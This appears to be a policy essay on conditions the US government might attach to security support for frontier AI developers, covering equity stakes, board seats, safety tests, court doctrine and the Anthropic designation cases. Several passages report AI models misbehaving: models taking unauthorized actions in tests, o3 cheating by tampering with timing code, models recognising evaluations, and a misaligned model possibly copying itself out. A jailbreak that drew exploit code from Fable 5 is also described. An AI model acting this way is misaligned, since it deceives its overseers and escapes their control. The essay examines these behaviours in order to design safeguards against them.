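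On July 2, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman had floated giving the government a 5% stake in each leading AI company. Tom's Hardware noted that this came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Altman's stated aim was to give Americans a share in AI's success, but the host of CFR's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised the possibility that he was trying to win friends in government. Both may be true, but a company isn't well placed to make a fully voluntary offer when officials have just delayed its product.

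These proposals are about sharing wealth and control, and shares are a poor way to pay for security. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion receives $40 million of security support a year for ten years, or $400 million. A fair payment would be about 0.04% of the company, far too little to give the government any influence. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or 125 times the value of the support.

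### Boards that already share control

A government-appointed director of an ordinary company has a fairly clear legal duty to the company and its shareholders, even when the agency that appointed them wants something else. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in the company's charter. This makes it easier for a director to vote against a dangerous release. But the charter's purpose isn't the same as government policy, so a director who voted to hold back a safe model because the White House wanted something to bargain with in trade talks would probably be breaching their duty.

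Someone other than the shareholders may also already control the board. Anthropic's trust elects most of its directors. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release. An extra seat can upset these arrangements by accident. If a trust elects four of seven directors and the government gets an eighth seat, the trust has four of eight and has lost its majority. The drafters would have to give the trust another seat as well, or settle for an observer. (A government that appoints too many directors can also turn the company into part of the state in law.)

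The government's other roles make the conflict worse. The Commerce Department tests frontier models and can force them off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. If the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion and a similar order cut the company's value by 10%, the public would lose $5 billion on paper. Officials might hesitate to give that order, or prefer to give it to a competitor in which the government had no shares. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce this favoritism, but officials might still hesitate, and newer companies would still compete against businesses the government partly owned.

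*The Shareholder President* adds that officials could use a stake to make a company serve their political interests, and the company might try to please them without being asked. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorized the government's investments and set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel that reported every 30 days. Everyone also expected the government to sell its stakes. The Intel deal has none of these safeguards.

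Because the government is also a customer, a director who works for it shouldn't hear the board discuss what price to charge the Pentagon or which uses to refuse. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to work on government matters that affect the finances of a company on whose board they sit, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. An official who took a developer's board seat would therefore usually have to stay out of testing that company's models, so the officials best qualified to judge the models' dangers are probably the wrong choice for the seat.

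### Whether a seat is worth having

The best argument for a board seat is that it keeps the government continuously informed. An inspector may visit twice a year and see what the developer shows, while a director hears about a planned merger, a cut to the security budget or a rushed release before it happens. A non-voting observer can give the same early warning without owing the company a director's duty. Resident examiners would learn more than a director or an observer about who can copy the weights, since boards mostly see summaries.

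The argument for shares is that taxpayers who help make a company valuable should get some of the gains. Jim Millstein, speaking in Columbia Law School's *Uncle Sam, Shareholder* (2026), expects governments to keep using equity after Trump leaves office and thinks guardrails will be important. Governments could, for example, take shares without votes. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes two law professors' proposal for a tax payable in stock, which would not give the government a controlling stake.

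The R Street Institute rejects every kind of state share in AI companies. It argues that officials would pick winners, that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that the United States would lose the open competition that put it ahead. It worries most about speech, because AI models increasingly shape what people read and learn, and an owner with political interests could press a company to change its models' answers. As a warning, it cites Granite City, where the government used its special rights to keep an unprofitable plant open.

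R Street treats a small passive stake and outright nationalization as versions of the same thing, which is too sweeping. A 5% stake without votes gives officials little power that they don't already have as regulators and customers. The warning about pressure is much stronger for vetoes and seats, and US Steel shows how quickly officials may use them. R Street's alternative, a broad tax, also seems a better way to share the gains than equity, because it would give the government less reason to favor particular companies. Close government ties can also hurt companies commercially. Quartz notes that allies might start to question whether American AI companies are too close to their government to act independently, as Washington did with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

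For security support, then, an observer is usually the most that a government should ask for, along with a narrow veto over selling the weights or the company to a foreign buyer. The observer clause might read:

"The observer may attend any discussion of security, testing or release and report it to the named agency, but must leave when the board discusses contracts or disputes with the government."

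The developer's lawyers will also want the observer to leave while they give legal advice, because the company can lose the right to keep that advice confidential if an outsider is present.

### A release over the government's objection

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the real contest is now over who decides when a model is safe to release, not who owns the company. A hypothetical case shows that these can be largely separate questions. A trust elects four of a developer's seven directors. Management wants to release a model on Monday, but government testers have found that it gives substantial help with making a pathogen. The government's representative asks for another month to fix the problem. The directors favor release by five votes to two.

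If the representative is an observer, she can argue her case and report the decision to her agency, but the release goes ahead. If she is an eighth director, she votes no and loses five to three. If she had persuaded one colleague to switch, the vote would have tied at four to four and the release would have failed. As a director, she also needs the company's permission to tell her agency what she heard, unless the agreement already gives it.

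The effect of a reserved veto depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over only foreign sales and moving the weights abroad wouldn't let the agency block a release. If the list includes "release of any model that has failed a government test", the agency can stop the release for as long as it likes, which is a good reason for a developer to refuse that wording. A golden share covering the same decisions is stronger, since a court could treat the board's decision as void. But officials might not need to go to court, because they could call the chief executive before the board meets, as they presumably did with US Steel, and the board might never vote.

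A government that owned 10% of a developer's common shares could not use them to block a model's release, because shareholders don't vote on product releases. It could oppose the directors at the next annual meeting, unless it had promised to support them, as the US government did at Intel. It could also sue the directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit, but the model would probably be out of date before the case ended.

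Even a majority of the votes might not give a government control of the board. A government with 60% of the votes could replace the board at an ordinary company, but at this one the trust would still elect four of the seven directors, so the government could elect only three unless it changed the charter. The delay clause in a testing agreement would have let it impose a delay of up to 30 days without owning any shares.

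## Making safety and alignment commitments a condition

A government could make some or all of its security support depend on the developer keeping safety commitments, which are promises about testing, safeguards or limits meant to prevent its models from causing harm even if they are never stolen. The most ambitious commitment is to prove that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend and no others.

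The US government does not currently make safety and alignment commitments a condition of security help. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers help against theft without mentioning safety commitments. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy, from aligning AI with human values under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 to protecting AI from outside attack.

### The case for a link

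Good security keeps a dangerous model away from spies, but the developer can still release it to millions of customers or use it carelessly inside the company. The models that took 19 unauthorized actions during the British tests of July 2026 had not been stolen. If the public pays to guard a model because it could do great harm, it has good reason to ask how the developer will prevent that same harm.

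Security support may also speed up development if the developer spends the savings on its next model. This effect is tiny for the richest developers. Support of $40 million a year is about 0.06% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, and threat warnings save developers no money because no company could have bought them. Support may speed up development more by helping developers meet their own security requirements. Some developers' safety policies have called for stronger security before the company moves on to more dangerous models, so public help can let a developer move on sooner.

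Security and safety also overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the security of model weights among the company's defenses against its own models misbehaving, presumably because a misaligned model might try to copy itself elsewhere. This overlap is a weaker argument for making safety commitments a condition than it seems, because a government that pays for security gets some safety without requiring it.

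### The case against

Withholding security help from a developer that fails a safety check makes little sense, because it leaves a model that officials have just found to be dangerous easier to steal. Security and safety are different problems, and a developer that handles safety badly may still need help with security.

Safety checks are also slow. The most thorough outside assessment of a developer so far took eleven weeks, while a developer that learns of a planned attack needs help the same day. If every kind of support had to wait for a safety review, models would be left exposed for months while the government decided whether to protect them.

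The most serious objection for developers is that an official who judges whether a model is aligned has to decide what values it should be aligned with. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether Claude's usage limits should rule out mass surveillance. If the same officials had controlled a security subsidy with an alignment condition, they could have called a refusal to help with surveillance a defect. Courts limit the government's power to impose values this way, but a developer that depends on the subsidy may give in without suing.

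These are good reasons not to make all support depend on one broad safety condition. They are much weaker reasons against a condition that exempts urgent help and covers only promises an outsider can check without judging the model's values.

### Frameworks and named tests

A promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. The framework states which abilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. California already requires large developers to publish one, so a subsidy condition adds something only if it requires the developer to follow its framework.

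A developer writes its own safety commitments and can change them. Anthropic, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. The new thresholds may be better, but a government that had subsidized security on the basis of the old ones would want a say in the change. An agreement should therefore refer to the version in force when the parties sign, and give the agency perhaps 30 days to object to any change.

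A commitment to run named tests is almost as easy to check, provided someone other than the developer runs them, but tests go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to separate strong ones from stronger ones. A clause that names a test in 2027 may be useless by 2028, so it is safer to name the body that chooses the tests and let it replace them every six months.

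Models can also recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models could tell whether a thousand prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own safety case that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real work sessions, with private details removed.

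METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, in some cases by tampering with the code that timed its work. Testers who read only the final score would have missed the cheating, so the agreement should give testers the full record of what the model did.

### When money depends on a score

Paying for a test result gives the developer a reason to improve the result by whatever method is cheapest. Suppose an agency pays $10 million if a developer's filter blocks at least 198 of 200 attempts to misuse a model, and the filter blocks 97% of such attempts on average. Its chance of passing is about 6%. If the developer may enter 20 slightly different but equally effective versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. The developer could then collect the payment without making the filter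 any safer or lying to anyone.

The developer could also train the filter on the test attacks, which would raise the score without helping much against new ones. Or it could make the filter block nearly everything that mentions computer security, which would earn a perfect score but make the model useless to the people who defend networks.

An agreement can prevent most of these shortcuts. The testers should write new attacks each time, the developer should enter one version per round, and the test should include harmless requests that the filter has to let through. Paying the developer to fix the faults that testers find, rather than for its score, also helps because it gives the developer less reason to hide them.

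### The filter that got Fable 5 back on the market

The US government has already let a model return to the market after its developer strengthened a safeguard. The case involved export controls rather than a subsidy, but it shows how a government and a developer can bargain over safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for everyone. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

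On June 26, officials let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after most customers had waited 19 days.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard.

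It isn't clear how much of this was a formal condition. Johnson, of the news site CyberScoop, reported an agreement with the Commerce Department to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Anthropic describes the classifier as its response to the government's order but doesn't call it a term of any deal. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

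The safety benefit is doubtful. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the Amazon research also said it wasn't geared toward attacks. The 99% figure measures the filter's success against one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the filter would perform against the next one. The new filter also blocks more of users' harmless coding requests.

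Anthropic also couldn't have known in advance what would satisfy the government, because no agreed standard existed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion would be the most useful in a support agreement. The Amazon finding would have scored low on it, and officials might have left the model alone.

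A promise to keep safeguards at a measured strength could then read:

"In 200 hours of testing with new methods, a team chosen by the agency shall find no jailbreak that gives substantial help with a listed harm beyond what other available models give."

The developer also has to keep the safeguards switched on between tests. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier. An annual test could easily miss a gap like that. An inexpensive remedy is to send the model a few forbidden requests automatically every day and raise an alarm if it answers one.

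### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Other commitments concern what happens inside the company, where outsiders can check little without the developer's cooperation. The best current example of a check made with that cooperation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

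METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can't check that evidence, so they have to take much of the case on trust. On December 4, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf to give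 a British parliamentary committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

Even so, METR's access revealed information that nobody could have learned from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

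Reviewers with less access can still find errors. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and agreed with its conclusion, but judged the evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

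Other developers will accept outside assessors too. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Redactions mattered much less in that report, since METR said that, apart from noted exceptions, none of the extra redacted information was important to its conclusions.

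A government that pays for security could ask for a stronger version of this arrangement. Cleared officials would read the full report, at the developer's offices if necessary, and redactions would apply only to the public version. The developer couldn't cancel an assessment once it had begun. The agency, rather than the developer, would choose the reviewers and appoint them for a fixed term, because METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so two a year at each of five developers would require only about six full-time staff.

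### Compute for safety, and pauses

A developer could promise to spend, say, 10% of its computing power on safety research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already proposes to publish how it divides its compute, and it plans to have several outside organizations monitor such figures. But when METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

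*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a possible audit in which the company logs the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips, and auditors sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they argue that the basic method isn't robust enough for that. A company could, for example, label a training run as work for customers. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a developer that had promised 10% might deliver only 4% without being caught.

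Even honest developers would have trouble defining safety research, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer can also use a tenth of its chips for safety research that achieves nothing. A promise to devote compute to safety research is therefore useful mainly as a source of information.

Before a developer can keep a promise to pause at a threshold, the parties have to agree that the threshold has been reached. Suppose the threshold is AI making progress twice as fast as before. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Experts with months of access couldn't have told a court whether the threshold had been reached.

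The same uncertainty surrounded Anthropic's real threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the November report as showing that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A pause clause would work better if the pause began when the outside reviewers judged a crossing more likely than not, and lasted until they finished their review.

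Security support is also far too small to buy a pause. If each day of delay costs the developer $10 million, as in the earlier compute example, a four-day pause would cancel out a year's support of $40 million. A developer that paused for a month would do so because it thought pausing was right or because a law required it.

### Proof of alignment

Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is aligned, so a developer can only offer an argument that it is. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. The conclusions of the supporting arguments range from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic's report also includes Claude's assessment of the argument, which is interesting but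 hardly an outside check.

Direct observation has limits too. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen work sessions and find no misbehavior, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.3% of sessions. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still have misbehavior in as many as 3,000 of them, and the number could be higher if the model behaves better when it suspects someone is watching.

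No developer could meet a condition that demanded proof that its model is safe. Officials would probably accept a weak proof and call the model safe, which is worse than making no claim. It would be more honest to require the developer to write down its argument for safety, let outside reviewers read the evidence, and publish the reviewers' opinion. No money would depend on whether that opinion is favorable.

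### "Steerable and controllable"

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, already sets something close to an alignment standard for the AI that national security agencies use. Section 2(c) requires that AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives".

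The definition leaves open who gives the objectives. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to track citizens who have broken no law, and an agency orders it to track them. The model's refusal is a success if "steerable" means the developer can make the model keep to safe limits, but a failure if it means the buyer can direct the model as it likes. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the second reading, "steerable to the commander’s intent", and asks who has the authority to set the limits.

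The memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, which would rule out the tracking in the example if it were illegal. This requirement helps less when a use is lawful but dangerous. According to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the new memorandum does not replace the Biden-era framework, which had banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for others.

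A support agreement that borrows these words should define them separately:

"'Controllable' means that authorized people can monitor and stop the model. 'Steerable' means that the model keeps to the limits in Annex A, whoever gives the instruction."

The parties would then argue about Annex A before signing, when the developer can still walk away.

### A clause with rising support

The objections to linking security support to safety commitments mostly disappear if the most urgent help comes without any safety condition and further support depends on checks. The table shows how $40 million a year of support could be divided, and the amounts are illustrative.

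| Support | Checks the developer must pass first | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Base: threat warnings, staff vetting, urgent help against attacks | None | No safety failure removes this support |
| Second level: $15 million a year and joint research | It follows its published framework, outside testers run current tests, and safeguards hold against new attacks | A release without a test the framework requires, test questions in the training data, or a filter that was off for more than a day without notice |
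| Third level: another $25 million a year and space at a secure site | Outside reviewers get full access, officials can read the unredacted report, and auditors can read the compute logs | A canceled check, withheld evidence, or logs that disagree with chip counts or power use by more than an agreed margin |

The operative clause could read:

"The agency shall provide base support regardless of safety check results. It shall add each higher level within 30 days after the assessor confirms that the developer has passed the checks for that level. A developer that fails a check has 60 days to correct the fault before it loses that level. A developer that conceals a failure immediately loses both higher levels."

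The assessor could be one of the federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for model testing. The developer should be able to appeal to a second assessor, because tests sometimes go wrong and a level is worth millions of dollars.

Most importantly, the parties should be able to name, before signing, an observation that would prove each promise broken. They could not do this for "The developer shall take alignment seriously", because no log or experiment could show that the developer had broken it. A better promise is "The developer shall not release a model until the assessor has tested that exact version", which an assessor can check by comparing the hash of the tested file with the hash of the one in use.

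## Which conditions a court may strike down

A developer can accept a condition and later ask a court to strike it down. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the US government may not require people to give up certain constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit, even one they aren't entitled to. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas college teacher without tenure claimed he had lost his job for criticizing the college's regents. The Supreme Court held that the college didn't have to renew his contract, but couldn't refuse because of his speech. NSPM-11 likewise gives developers no right to security help, but the doctrine still limits the conditions officials can attach to it.

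A drafter can check a proposed condition with five questions, in this order:

1. Does a statute let the agency ask for this?
2. Is the condition clear, and does it serve the purpose of the support?
3. Does it control what the developer says or does outside the supported program?
4. Does it take property, or waive a right that the government couldn't override directly?
5. Did the developer really consent, or did it sign under a threat?

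The statute comes first because courts generally prefer not to decide constitutional questions if they can avoid them.

### Authority and clear terms

An agency's powers come from Congress or the Constitution, and a White House memorandum can't add to them. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. When Anthropic sued, the government conceded that no statute allowed this, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Whoever drafts a condition should therefore be able to name the statute that authorizes it.

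A recipient of federal money must also be able to tell what it is agreeing to. The Supreme Court developed this rule for grants to states, and in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) it applied the same reasoning to a private physical-therapy business. A vague condition such as "The developer shall cooperate on safety" is therefore risky for the government as well as the developer.

The condition should also relate to what the money is for. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed drinking before 21, partly because the drinking age affects road safety. Courts are less certain to require the same link for a private company, but a close link helps the government answer nearly every other objection.

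### Speech outside the program

The government can decide what its money pays for. In 1988 it barred clinics in a federal family-planning program from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The clinics had to keep any abortion-related work physically and financially separate from the funded project. The Supreme Court upheld these rules 5–4 in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), reasoning that the clinics could still speak freely outside that project.

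*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) set the limit on conditions attached to federal funding. Groups that took federal money to fight HIV abroad had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with prostitutes, whom they needed to reach. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement six to two because a group can't profess a belief while running the funded program and drop it in the rest of its work. A separate ban on spending the money to promote prostitution was not at issue.

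Courts are much less likely to strike down conditions on conduct than conditions on speech. Many law schools restricted military recruiters in protest at the ban on openly gay people serving. Congress responded with a law that would withhold federal funds from their universities unless military recruiters got the same access as other employers. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), all eight participating justices upheld the law because it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and because Congress could have required the access directly.

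### Property and threats

Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida and offered to preserve about 11 more. Officials told him to build on one acre or pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and they denied the permit when he refused. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that such a demand must be connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. The rule applies even if the demand is for money and the owner turns it down.

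*Koontz* is about land permits, and a court may well limit it to them. It fits a subsidy poorly, since an AI developer can do without one. It would fit better if officials refused to lift an export control until a developer gave the government 5% of its shares, because the shares would have nothing to do with the danger that the control addresses.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress someone's views. New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court found that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. To identify coercion, lower courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener and mentioned consequences,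 and whether the listener took the words as a threat.

A hard bargain isn't coercion in this sense. An agency that offers test attacks in return for inspections, and withholds them if the developer refuses, is only negotiating. It risks a coercion claim if it hints that refusal could affect the developer's export licenses. Even then, a developer can invoke *Vullo* only if the agency was targeting its speech. Other developers would have to rely on the limits of the licensing statute or claim duress under contract law, which is hard for a company with good lawyers to prove.

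### Four sample conditions

**Thirty days of testing access before release** looks fairly likely to survive a court challenge. It resembles the recruiters' access in *FAIR*, and the test results show how much protection the model needs. One weakness is authority, because Executive Order 14409 creates no duty to submit models. Another is delay, because a developer that plans to publish its weights but can't do so during the tests may argue that the government is holding up speech. Courts haven't settled whether weights count as speech, so the agreement should make giving access and delaying release separate duties.

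Trade secrets are property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim to compensation for data it had submitted for a license knowing that officials could disclose it. The company could have a claim for data it had submitted under an explicit legal guarantee of confidentiality. The confidentiality terms in a testing agreement may therefore determine whether a developer is compensated if officials misuse its secrets.

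**Unannounced inspection** may violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required a warrant for surprise safety inspections of a business that had refused entry. The Court makes exceptions for a few heavily regulated industries, such as guns and liquor, but has never added AI. Consent can replace a warrant, though, and in *Wyman v. James* (1971) the Court let New York end welfare payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. The condition should survive if it names the rooms and records inspectors may examine, and if a developer that refuses entry loses support rather than facing forced entry. The developer can't consent to searches of its employees' homes or personal phones.

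**A ban on criticizing the program** would almost certainly fail. It controls the developer's speech everywhere, which is the defect in *Alliance for Open Society*, and protects no model. The Supreme Court also held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that a county can't ordinarily end a trash hauler's contract because he criticized its board, though courts weigh the government's interests as a contracting party. A lawful clause would protect secrets instead:

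"The developer shall not disclose the security information listed in Annex B. Nothing in this agreement limits its criticism of the government."

**A duty to remove usage limits for the military** is the hardest condition to judge. It is probably lawful as a term of purchase, since the Pentagon can decline to buy a model it can't use as it wishes. It is much harder to defend as a condition on security support, because lifting a ban on autonomous weapons does nothing to keep spies away from the weights. A free-speech objection may not succeed. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to allow certain uses of a product isn't speech, even when the company explains its principles. The post makes an exception for a company forced to create custom expression, which might cover an order to retrain a model. Two courts have considered what the government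 may do to a developer that refuses this term.

### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In talks that began in fall 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage limits, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the February 24 meeting where Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act, he also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26.

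The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and the ban on dealings with military contractors. The formal decision came on March 3 and was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

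The Pentagon relied on two laws with similar purposes, section 3252 of title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so on March 9 Anthropic sued both there and in California.

### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin found that it couldn't prove this. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement, and in his memorandum Michael had attributed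 the rising risk partly to the company's hostility "through the press".

Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The designation also violated section 3252, because officials never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the required risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Amicus Curiae Brief in support of Anthropic* (2026) had argued that the government was imposing unconstitutional conditions, but Lin decided the speech claim on retaliation grounds, so how the unconstitutional conditions doctrine applies to an AI developer remains untested.

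On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, whatever the motive. The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon will need new versions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also describes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who read "manipulate" as requiring deception and argued that the law doesn't reach a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

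| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterward was enough |
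| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute before her. They disagree more directly about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view, since he threatened the designation before Amodei's public refusal and presented signing as the way to avoid it. But the dispute was already in the press, and a disagreement over a contract term doesn't explain why every civilian agency had to stop using Claude. Lin's account fits those broader orders better, while the D.C. Circuit's is more plausible for the narrower exclusion it reviewed.

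Commentators also disagree. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower law. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is real, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by changing vendors, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

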